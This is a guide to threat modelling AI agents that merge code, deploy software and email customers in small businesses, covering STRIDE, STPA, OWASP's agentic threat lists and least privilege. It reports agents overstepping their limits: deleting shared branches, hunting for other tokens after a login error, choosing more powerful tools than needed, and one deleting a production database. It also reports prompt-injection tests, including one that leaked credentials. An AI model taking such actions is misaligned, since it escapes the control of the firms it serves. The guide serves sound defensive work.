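# Threat modelling AI agents that merge code, deploy software or email customers in small and mid-sized businesses

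## What these agent workflows are and why small firms run them differently

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the next step of a job and carries it out through software tools. Businesses use agents to merge code, change the live systems their customers depend on and answer customers' email. Each of these is a write action, meaning a step that changes something outside the agent, and each can go wrong because of an attack on the firm or a mistake by the agent. Threat modelling means looking for such failures before they happen and writing a threat model, which records what a system does, what can go wrong, what the firm will do about it and how the firm checked.

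A threat model should cover the whole agent workflow, meaning the business process in which an agent does one or more steps, together with its triggers, data, tools and people. Large companies have security staff to do this modelling, but a firm of twelve may have to rely on its owner, two developers and an outside IT contractor. The firm's agent may well run on the login of whoever set it up.

### How an agent works

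The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or restart a server itself. An ordinary program gives the model instructions, such as "answer questions about orders and never offer more than ten per cent off", and a list of tools, each with a short description. A tool is a function the program can run, such as "search the orders database" or "send an email". To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces either another tool call or a final answer.

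Most tools connect to systems that require a credential, which is a password, key or token tied to an account that proves who is making the request. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, uses the term "non-human identities" for the machine accounts and keys that agents use, and warns that these may lack the session-based oversight that comes with a person's login. Some agents also have a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one run to the next.

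The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide for small and mid-sized firms, describes an agent that detects a delayed shipment, emails the customer an apology and offers a discount code, all on its own. Its first tool call might fetch the day's late parcels from the carrier. The second would use an order number from that result to look up the customer's name and address, the third would create the code and the fourth would send the email. If the second call showed that the order had been cancelled, the agent could skip the discount and close the case. Each result affects the next step, whereas in older automation a programmer fixed every step in advance. The agent can therefore handle cases nobody planned for, but an early wrong result can spoil every later step. OWASP notes that designs range from hard-coded sequences in which a model fills the gaps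 to agents in which the model determines every step.

By late 2026 agents could do much of the routine work in all three jobs. A coding agent given a plain description of a fault could find the code responsible, write a fix, run the tests and try again if they failed. It could often work through a task that would take a skilled developer a day. OWASP describes deployment set-ups in which one agent plans the release, another monitors performance and a third handles rollbacks. One of the Cyber Readiness Institute's examples is a sales agent that researches a new lead, drafts a personal email and schedules the follow-up. Such agents appeal to owners who cannot afford to hire another developer or staff a support desk.

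### One software change, from pull request to production

Suppose an online shop's checkout rounds sales tax the wrong way. The shop's code is kept in a repository, which stores every past version, and the official version is called the main branch. A developer or an agent copies the main branch, corrects the rounding in the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the edits into the main branch. The pull request shows a colleague line by line what would change. The checkout that customers use has not changed at this point.

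Opening the pull request usually sets off automated tests, small programs that check known cases, such as the tax on an item priced at 19.99. They catch only mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A reviewer then reads the change and approves it or sends it back. After approval, merging makes the edits part of the main branch.

A build pipeline, which is a fixed series of automated steps, then turns the code into a program ready to run, often with another round of tests. Deployment puts the new program into production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. It may also run a migration, a script that changes the structure of the database, for instance by adding a column for the tax rate or deleting an old one.

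An agent may now act alone at nearly every step that a person used to handle. It may write the fix, open the pull request, review it (sometimes a second agent does this), merge it, start the deployment and watch the error logs afterwards. The tests and the build follow fixed rules, so they don't need a model.

In a small firm, permission to merge code may also be permission to deploy it. Many hosting platforms can automatically deploy every change to the main branch. When that setting is on, an agent with permission to merge can change production, even if nobody gave it a deployment tool. The owner may not know whether the setting is on.

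### One customer email, from inbox to reply

The customer who paid the wrong tax writes to the shop's support address. A rule or an agent sorts the message as a billing question. The agent looks up the customer and the order, compares the tax charged with the tax due, and drafts a reply. In a cautious setup a person reads the draft and sends it, while an agent with the widest permissions sends the reply itself and perhaps issues the refund too.

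Email takes a much shorter route than code and passes through fewer checks. An ordinary mail system has no equivalent of automated tests, so a reply promising a refund the shop does not give is sent as easily as a correct one. Unless the firm has added its own check, the only safeguard is the person who reads the draft, and that is the step a busy firm is most tempted to drop.

### What the firm can undo

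The three write actions differ sharply in reversibility: how completely, how fast and at what cost the firm can undo them.

A merge is the easiest of these actions to undo. The repository still holds the earlier version, so a developer can revert the change, and if the code has not yet reached production, no customer has used it. Reverting gets harder once other people have built on the merged code. If the merge put a password into a public repository, reverting is not enough. Strangers may have copied the password within minutes, so the firm also has to replace it.

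After a deployment, hosting platforms commonly keep the previous release and can restore it within minutes. This is called a rollback, and it does not restore the data. Suppose a faulty release goes live at 3 p.m. and starts overwriting delivery addresses. A rollback at 3:30 p.m. stops the damage but leaves the overwritten addresses wrong. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m., restoring all of it loses thirteen and a half hours of genuine orders. Somebody can instead copy only the lost addresses from the backup, which keeps the orders but may take a day's work. Without a backup, the old addresses may be gone for good.

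A firm cannot take back an email to a customer once its mail server has handed it over, because the copy is then on a system that somebody else controls. "Undo send" buttons work by holding a message back for a few seconds, and the recall functions in office mail programs generally work only between colleagues in the same organisation. If the email was wrong, the firm can only send a correction.

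Owners may be inclined to hand email to an agent first because it looks like the least technical of the three jobs. Email should come last if the only concern is how easily a mistake can be undone, but the amount of harm a mistake can do also matters. One clumsy reply to one customer does little harm, while a deployment that wipes the orders table can close a business. Email becomes dangerous mainly when an agent sends the same mistake to the whole customer list before anyone has read the first copy.

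### How many small firms do this

Surveys define small and medium-sized firms differently. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), a survey for the OECD, uses the bands common in Europe: micro firms have up to 9 employees, small firms 10 to 49 and medium firms 50 to 249. Commercial surveys often include larger firms. IDC's *SMBs in the Age of AI* (2026), which the software company Sage commissioned, counts firms with up to 499 employees as medium.

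Official figures on AI use by firm size are plentiful. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the United States, and *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), covers Britain. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies, and the OECD (2026) has published averages across its member countries.

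| Where and when | Smaller firms using AI | Larger firms using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to May 2026 | under 20% (4 or fewer staff) | 37% (250 or more) | U.S. Census Bureau |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 28% (0 to 9 staff) | 49% (250 or more) | ONS |
| France, February to April 2026, generative AI only | 64% (20 to 49 staff) | 83% (1,000 or more) | Genre and Parpais |
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.4% (small firms) | 52.0% (large firms) | OECD |

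*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) summarises Eurostat data for 2025, in which 19.95% of EU firms with ten or more staff used AI, as did 23.06% of German firms with 10 to 49. Larger firms are still more likely to use AI in more recent American data. Poleg, in *AI adoption by firm size*, charts the Census series to 9 August 2026 and finds that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use it.

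Levels of AI use are hard to compare across countries. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, the French survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 staff, and ONS counts firms that use any one technology from a list. But in every country, larger firms use AI more. The gap is widening in the United States, where use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

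Among firms that use AI, the smallest seem to use it more extensively. ONS found that 17% of AI-using firms with fewer than ten staff use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more, though it treats these answers as early indications. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 companies shows a similar pattern. Business Day (2026) reported that only 7% used AI intensely and that these tended to be small, young service companies.

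Far fewer firms use agents, and the estimates are less certain. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 16% of firms used AI and 7% of those users had agentic AI, or about one firm in a hundred. Its telephone survey of 3,500 firms is now old, having run between February and May 2025. In the OECD survey, conducted around the turn of 2026, 3.6% of AI-using respondents deployed agents, mostly for routine tasks such as bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns. Bianchini and colleagues reached their respondents through online platforms, and about three quarters of the AI users were Japanese, so the figure does not describe small firms in general. Genre and Parpais found that a quarter of French generative AI users had "coding tools, AI agents, etc.", a category too broad to isolate agents. Their results do suggest looking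 for agents in information and communication, the sector that includes software companies, where 78% of generative AI users had specialised tools of some kind, counting assistants along with coding tools and agents.

None of these surveys counts firms that let an agent merge, deploy or send without asking for approval, and ONS is still exploring how to measure agentic workflows. The surveys probably undercount agents. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology and acknowledges that this misses tools staff adopt on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

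### What is different in a small firm

The most consequential difference is who controls access. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* reports that at many smaller organisations, the security team is one IT generalist, an outside provider or an owner with other work to do. If that person also sets up the agent, the quickest way to make it work is to connect it through their own account, which has access to everything. The Cyber Readiness Institute therefore tells buyers to ask vendors whether an agent has its own identity or uses the owner's. An agent using the owner's login may then stay connected for a long time, since only 13% of the firms that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed regularly review staff access to their systems, and 46% have minimal security measures or none.

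DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports that micro businesses typically have no in-house IT department, and that 44% of them use an external security provider. One small-firm chief executive told the interviewers that the IT provider "has the final say in control". Such a provider may look after laptops and passwords without knowing that a developer has connected an agent to the code repository. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had any practice for managing its security risks. Only 21% of micro businesses have a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large ones, so staff at a small firm will probably have to improvise when an agent damages something.

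Small firms commonly share inboxes and lack separate test environments, though the evidence for this comes more from everyday practice than from statistics. Several people, and now an agent, may read and answer mail from one support address. Anyone can write to that address, and the sent folder may not show which of them wrote a given reply. A test environment, a copy of production on which to try changes, costs money every month and takes effort to keep realistic. A firm without one tests its changes in production, so its agent experiments on live data.

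Small firms also rent hosted platforms for nearly everything, including their code, website, database and email, so they can restrict an agent only as finely as each platform's settings allow. Increasingly, they rent the agents too. According to the Cyber Readiness Institute, a small business can now build an agent "with only a few clicks", and many rely on third-party templates and plug-ins, some of which are badly made or contain backdoors. The person building the agent need not be a programmer and may never see a list of the permissions the template requested. Governments have started to publish advice for these firms, such as NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026).

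An advantage of being small is that it is easier to keep track of AI use. ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they use AI. In a firm of twelve, the owner can ask everyone in a morning which agents they run and what those agents can access, which is the list a threat model has to start from.

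## Threats, accidents and failure modes: what the analysis has to cover

Once the owner knows which agents the firm runs and what they can access, the next step is to work out what could go wrong. Security specialists usually look for attackers, while safety engineers look for accidents. An agent that can read customer records and send email can do the same harm through an attack or an accident, so a small firm needs some of the vocabulary and methods of both fields.

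### One invoice, four causes

Suppose the online shop also supplies cafés, and its support agent can fetch any invoice and email it to any address. Birch Café then receives an invoice showing the prices that its competitor, Alder Café, pays.

The agent may have sent Alder's invoice to Birch because of an attack, in which someone at Birch wrote to the support address posing as Alder's bookkeeper and asked for it. It could also have been a bug, where Birch asked for its own invoice and the agent requested the right one, but the accounts program returned a file left over from the previous request. Or the owner's instruction may have been ambiguous. It said to send "the latest invoice on the account", but both cafés buy through one wholesaler's account, and the latest invoice was Alder's. The model may also have made an error, where the instruction was clear and the records were correct, but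 a search returned both cafés and the model copied the wrong invoice number into its tool call.

A threat is a potential cause of harm. In security work it usually means somebody acting on purpose, such as the person at Birch who wants Alder's prices. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Here, the vulnerability is that nothing checks whether the person asking is entitled to the invoice. A failure mode is a specific way a step can go wrong, whatever the cause. In all four stories, the failure mode is that the agent emails an invoice to the wrong customer. Risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it would do.

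"Hazard" is a term from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A loss can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information. The shop's hazard is an outgoing message that pairs one customer's invoice with another customer's address. If the message bounces, no loss follows. The shop controls what it sends but not who reads it, so it should focus on preventing the hazard.

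The shop could verify who is asking, fix the accounts program, reword the instruction or stop relying on the model to copy invoice numbers, but each repair would address only one of the four causes. A check at the moment of sending could block the wrong invoice in all four cases. The mail program would compare the customer number on the attached invoice with the one on record for the recipient's address, and refuse to send if they differed. It would have to read the attached file itself, because if the bug were the cause, the invoice number the agent asked for would look correct. Each café would also need its own customer number, separate from the wholesaler's.

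### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, organises the work around four questions. The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the workflow. For the shop, that could be one page showing who can write to the support address, which records the agent reads and what it can send. The answer to "What can go wrong?" is a list of failures, including the misdirected invoice. To answer "What are we going to do about it?", the shop decides how to handle each failure and names someone to carry out the decision.

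A busy firm is most likely to skip the Threat Modeling Manifesto's question "Did we do a good enough job?" The shop could answer it by creating two dummy customers, asking for one's invoice from the other's address and checking whether the mail program blocks it. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) leaves out the word "enough", but the manifesto's wording suits a firm of twelve better because it cannot pursue every possible failure.

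The questions need no special training. According to Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide*, anyone who asks them is already threat modelling. But an owner who has never seen an agent go wrong may have little to write under "What can go wrong?", and a more structured method helps with that question.

### STRIDE: what an adversary can do

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 as a checklist for finding attacks on software. Its name comes from the initials of the six kinds of attack it covers. An analyst draws the system and marks its trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The analyst then considers all six attacks at each boundary. The shop's support address is one boundary, since anybody can write to it.

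| Category | What the adversary does | Example in an agent workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Writes to support as Alder's bookkeeper |
| Tampering | Alters data or code without permission | Changes a document that the coding agent relies on |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that no record can prove | Denies having asked for a new delivery address, when the shop kept no log |
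| Information disclosure | Obtains data they have no right to see | Receives Alder's invoice |
| Denial of service | Stops the system working for others | Sends so many messages that the agent uses up its monthly allowance |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | Gets an agent with refund permission to pay a refund nobody approved |

STRIDE suits systems whose boundaries stay fixed after the analyst defines them. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, point out that an agent's model decides at runtime which boundaries to cross. A single message might lead the agent to read a file, query a database and send the results outside the firm. OWASP also says that STRIDE is based on traditional software weaknesses and needs to be extended for AI.

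The checklist also assumes an adversary. "Information disclosure" describes the outcome of all four invoice examples, but an analyst who asks only what an adversary could do will probably find the example with the impostor and miss the one with the wholesaler's account.

### STPA: when an action is unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding how accidents can happen in complex systems, including accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars on a ferry in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferry sailed, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. An agent workflow can fail in the same way. A coding agent may correctly merge a change that needs further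 testing, and a hosting platform may correctly deploy everything on the main branch, but together they put the change into production before it has been fully tested.

The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, usually no more than seven to ten hazards. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they identify when each action in the diagram would be unsafe. Finally, they work backwards to find out why those unsafe actions might happen.

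An action can be unsafe in four ways: the agent omits it; takes it at all; takes it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these to the three write actions.

| Action | Omitted | Taken | Mistimed or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge code | A fix for a known security flaw stays out of the main branch | The change contains a password and the repository is public | Code that needs a new database column goes in before the migration that adds it | Does not apply to a single merge |
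| Deploy software | Customers keep paying the wrong tax after the fix is ready | The release deletes a column that the invoicing program still uses | The new program starts before the migration finishes | A gradual release halts halfway, leaving two incompatible versions running, or carries on after errors rise |
| Email customers | Nobody tells a customer that the delivery is cancelled | The message contains another customer's invoice | "We have paid your refund" goes out before the payment succeeds | A price notice reaches half the list, or reminders continue after the customer pays |

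The column for actions that stop too soon or go on too long covers only actions with a duration, so it does not apply to a single merge. It would apply to an agent that merged a batch of related updates and stopped partway through. This is why Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check every box they leave empty.

Each entry needs to record the context that makes an action unsafe. Sending invoices is part of the support agent's job, and it is unsafe only when an invoice goes to someone it doesn't belong to. The analyst can turn that condition into a rule that the agent must not send an invoice to anyone except the customer being billed. The rule specifies what has to be true, and the firm can choose how to enforce it.

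Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but an analyst may still miss situations in which a merge could do harm. They also report that STPA found more ways for accidents to happen than older methods did in every comparison, but STPA is their own method, and their handbook predates today's agents.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the private appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody attacked it and every tool worked.

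The researchers derived two requirements from the losses that users and attendees would want to avoid. The agent must keep private information out of its notifications unless the user authorises it, and it must promptly tell every attendee about a change. A search for attacks might have led to the privacy rule but would probably have missed the duty to notify, because failing to notify is an omission.

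Doshi and colleagues then turned the requirements into rules on tool calls and tested them in a formal model, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. They did not test a live agent, and the protection depends on someone labelling the private data correctly.

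### What the catalogues contain

A firm that can't think of more threats can consult OWASP's *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* (version 1.1, December 2025), which lists seventeen (T1 to T17). They include misuse of an agent's tools and permissions, false information planted in its memory, attempts to overwhelm the people who supervise it, and interference between agents that work together. OWASP compiled the list from earlier work by the US standards body NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and security vendors.

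Fifteen of the guide's seventeen entries describe an attack or a compromised component. The exceptions are poor record-keeping (T8) and misaligned or deceptive behaviour (T7), in which an agent pursues its goal by harmful means. The guide's main table describes T7 as arising without direct malicious input, but a longer description also attributes it to attackers. A bookkeeping agent that misreads a date would be hard to place on the list.

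OWASP's shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out alongside version 1.1. Its entries are:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) reports that hundreds of contributors helped to write the list and an expert board reviewed it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists the organisations consulted, which range from NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to Airbus and JPMorgan. The announcement gives example incidents for six of the ten entries but no frequencies, so the list is best read as informed opinion about what matters. Its example of a rogue agent is the Replit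 case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

Two other catalogues serve mainly security specialists. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, starting with the language model and including agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, monitoring, compliance and the wider ecosystem of agents. Its main contribution is a way to trace an attack from one layer to the next.

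Leath and Huang show what this adds by scanning a sample agent that has five tools. Their scanner found nine threats and traced a path from a user's message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and change files. They report that every tool-using agent they scanned had critical findings, but the scanner is their own, and that result depends largely on how it defines "critical". OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but does not use it in its guide, partly because formal methods can put newcomers off.

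Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took a broader view in May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they wrote together, they sort risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions only when it starts up.
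- Behaviour risks include an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which part of the system caused an action.

These categories overlap. The misdirected invoice is a privilege problem, because the agent could fetch every customer's invoice, and may also be a behaviour problem. The agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario and do not count incidents. They recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

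The best evidence on ordinary malfunctions comes from *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026). They collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, where many developers keep their code and discuss its faults. To find the GitHub episodes, they narrowed about 7,000 search results to 467 issues and pull requests that described a genuine failure, and many described more than one. A software engineer classified the episodes with a language model as a second reviewer, and another person independently classified a sample of 150. Agreement between the two people ranged from 0.65 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

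The resulting taxonomy has 65 types of failure in 16 families. Of the GitHub episodes, 51.7% originated in the agent's behaviour, 47.5% in something outside the agent and 0.8% in both. The most common type was a fault in an outside tool or service (26.3%), followed by the agent's misuse of a tool (14.9%). Research papers focused more on planning and reasoning. When Li and colleagues tested the finished taxonomy on 69 records from later papers, 68 fitted an existing type.

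Li and colleagues warn that these percentages do not show how often failures happen in practice. Developers are more likely to report a crash than a poor decision, which can go unnoticed. The GitHub searches also ended in August 2025, before the current generation of models, and covered developers who build agent software, whereas most small firms rent theirs. The figures are still a good reason for firms to look beyond the model when an agent fails.

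The catalogues also use the same terms differently. In OWASP's list, "tool misuse" means an attacker has manipulated an agent into abusing its tools. Li and colleagues use it for an agent's own mistakes, such as inventing an input. A firm that copies the term into its threat model should state which meaning it intends.

### Whether to analyse attacks and accidents together

The argument for a joint analysis is that an impostor and a model error can do harm through the same permissions. The support agent could send Alder's invoice to Birch because it had access to every invoice and could email any address. Narrowing either permission reduces the harm in both cases. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shift attention from the attacker to the system structure that made the loss possible. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*,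 proposes a single definition of safety and security, and separates both from reliability. For example, a support agent that reliably sends any invoice to anyone who asks is still unsafe.

The six agencies also recommend using STPA to consider safety and security together. This suits a small firm because the same few people can do one analysis instead of two.

However, the argument about permissions mainly covers harmful actions that an agent takes and largely leaves out necessary actions that it fails to take. Taking away the agent's permission to email customers prevents it from misdirecting invoices, but it also means customers won't hear about a cancelled delivery unless a person tells them. Tighter permissions would not have prevented most of the outside faults in the GitHub data either. When a payment service is down, for example, the agent needs a sensible way to stop and tell someone.

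The cause of a failure still matters when deciding where to fix it. Li and colleagues looked at 50 of the GitHub episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 failures began outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten outside it. They fixed four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the invoice example, in which rewriting the agent's instructions would not fix a faulty accounts program.

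A more serious objection is that attacks, unlike accidents, are deliberate. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham compare designing against a hostile opponent to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors. An estimate based on random errors can be badly wrong when someone is trying to cause failures.

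Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between accidents and attacks. Suppose the support agent picks the wrong invoice once in 1,000 emails, and a filter misses one such mistake in 100. At 50 emails a day, a wrong invoice gets out about once every five and a half years, which the owner might accept. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 100 chance of getting through, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can then reuse whatever worked. Doshi and colleagues make the same point about filters that rely on a model's judgement, which catch more attacks, though a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

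Little data is available to correct the estimate. *Schneider on Security* notes the lack of authoritative figures on successful attacks, partly because some victims cannot disclose the attacks. It also argues that a system built to tolerate faults does not automatically resist attacks.

This objection defeats an analysis that treats an attack as another random fault, but it is much weaker against STPA, which does not depend on likelihood. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and tell analysts to record an unsafe action even when a safeguard already exists. The misdirected invoice belongs on the list however rarely it might happen. STPA-Sec, the security extension, keeps the same losses, hazards and unsafe actions, and adds deliberate causes when the analyst asks why an unsafe action might occur.

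The firm can therefore keep one list of harmful actions and judge its safeguards differently for each kind of cause. A filter that catches 99% of mistakes is useful against accidents but protects only modestly against someone who can keep trying, while a mail program that blocks every mismatched invoice helps against both.

An impostor could still get around that refusal by first getting the shop to change the email address on Alder's record and then asking for the invoice. The addresses would match, so the check would pass. A study of accidents could easily miss this, because two unrelated mistakes would rarely combine this way, whereas an attacker can arrange the combination deliberately. Working through STRIDE after STPA should expose the problem, since changing the record is tampering. The shop could then require confirmation through Alder's existing address before changing it.

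## Authority: what an agent can do, as opposed to what it was told to do

An agent's authority is everything its credentials allow it to do, whatever its instructions say. A permission is a rule that another system enforces when the agent makes a request. For example, a shop's mail program can block invoices addressed to the wrong customer, regardless of what the model outputs. The shop could instead instruct the agent to "never send a customer someone else's invoice". That instruction is easy to add and would probably prevent most mistakes, but the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

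### Why instructions do not limit the damage

Suppose the support agent can issue refunds, and its instructions cap each one at $50. The key it uses can refund any order from the past 90 days, and those orders total $180,000. The blast radius, meaning the most damage one wrong action or one misused credential can do, is $180,000, because the payment service doesn't enforce the $50 cap. If the service rejected refunds above $50, the agent could still issue hundreds of small ones. A further limit of ten refunds a day would cap the daily loss at $500.

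Better instructions and better models make a wrong refund less likely, but the $180,000 is still at risk. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that instructions and training shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. Anthropic cites a test of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

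The model did far worse when the instruction came from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The prompt included a step that sent cloud credentials outside the company. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the leak.

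Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from the shared repository, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other tokens it could use.

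*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool than they need. Each of its 544 simulated tasks offered three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while three stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2, one of the better models, chose a powerful tool straight away in five tasks, but chose one in 35 tasks after two limited tools had returned temporary errors.

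Telling the models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so after errors. Training two small models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help, and one of them became more likely to choose powerful tools. Newer models may do better, but a firm that gives an agent both a powerful tool and a limited one, and asks it to use the limited one, is relying on the model's judgement, which is weakest when something has already gone wrong. Least privilege avoids this by giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

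### How authority builds up

A small firm rarely decides to give an agent access to everything, but access can build up through shortcuts. The shop's support agent first uses the owner's login. Later the stock program and the newsletter tool also need access to the shop platform, so a developer creates one service account (an account meant for software) for all three, with every permission that any of them needs. Each can now do whatever the other two can. The developer also pastes a hosting token into a settings file to test a deployment and leaves it there.

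The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) suggests that these habits are common. Of the 228 IT and security professionals surveyed, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% said they let agents run under a person's identity, and 74% said agents often received more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey. The respondents came from organisations of all sizes, and small firms without security staff may well do worse.

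Tokens left in files can keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64% of credentials that had been valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. It also found 24,008 passwords and keys in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and at least 2,117 of them still worked. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often tell users to put keys directly in these files.

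Most of an account's access goes unused, which makes it easy to forget. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A business owner may go ten years without opening the menu for deleting the customer database, but an agent using the owner's login might find the delete function in its first week while trying to fix an error.

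The Australian Signals Directorate's guide illustrates the danger with an invented procurement agent. To save time, an organisation gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

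### Listing what each credential allows

The owner should list credentials as well as agents, since one agent may hold several and several agents may share one. For each credential, the list records what it can read, change, delete and send, on which systems, and until when. It should also name the person responsible. The shop's first attempt might look like this:

| Credential and system | Read | Change | Delete | Send | Expires |
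|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's login to the office suite, used by the support agent | All mail and files | Files, staff accounts and passwords | All mail and files | Email to anyone, as the owner | Never |
| Shared service account on the shop platform, used by three automations | Customers, orders and invoices | Prices, orders and customer records | Customer records | Newsletters to the whole list | Never |
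| Hosting token in a developer's settings file | Production database and stored keys | The live program and its settings | The database and its backups | Anything, through code it deploys | Never |
| Coding agent's token for one repository | That repository | Its own branches | Its own branches | Comments on pull requests | In 30 days |

The entries should come from each platform's permissions page. The agent's instructions don't show what it can do, and the owner's memory of the setup is not much more reliable. Where the page is vague, someone can try the action on a dummy record. If nobody can establish whether a token can delete backups, the token should be listed as able to delete them.

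Some of an agent's authority comes from how its permissions combine with each other or with other systems. If merged code deploys automatically, an agent that can merge code can also change production. An agent that can read the owner's mailbox can read password-reset links, so it may be able to log in to any service that relies on email alone to reset a login. According to OWASP, agents can also combine tools in ways that bypass the restrictions on each one, for example by fetching sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a reply that a customer sees.

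In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations maintained a real-time inventory of their agents. A firm of twelve people can fill in the table in an afternoon. It doesn't need to update it in real time, only when somebody connects an agent or leaves the firm.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Suppose the shop has an assistant in its staff chat that answers questions from any employee. The owner connected it to the shop's file storage with an administrator's account so that it could find any document.

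1. A warehouse worker, who has no access to the payroll folder, asks the assistant what the two developers earn.
2. The model treats this as an ordinary question and writes a tool call requesting the payroll file.
3. The file storage service checks the credential on the request, finds that it belongs to an administrator and returns the file.
4. The assistant puts the salaries in its reply.
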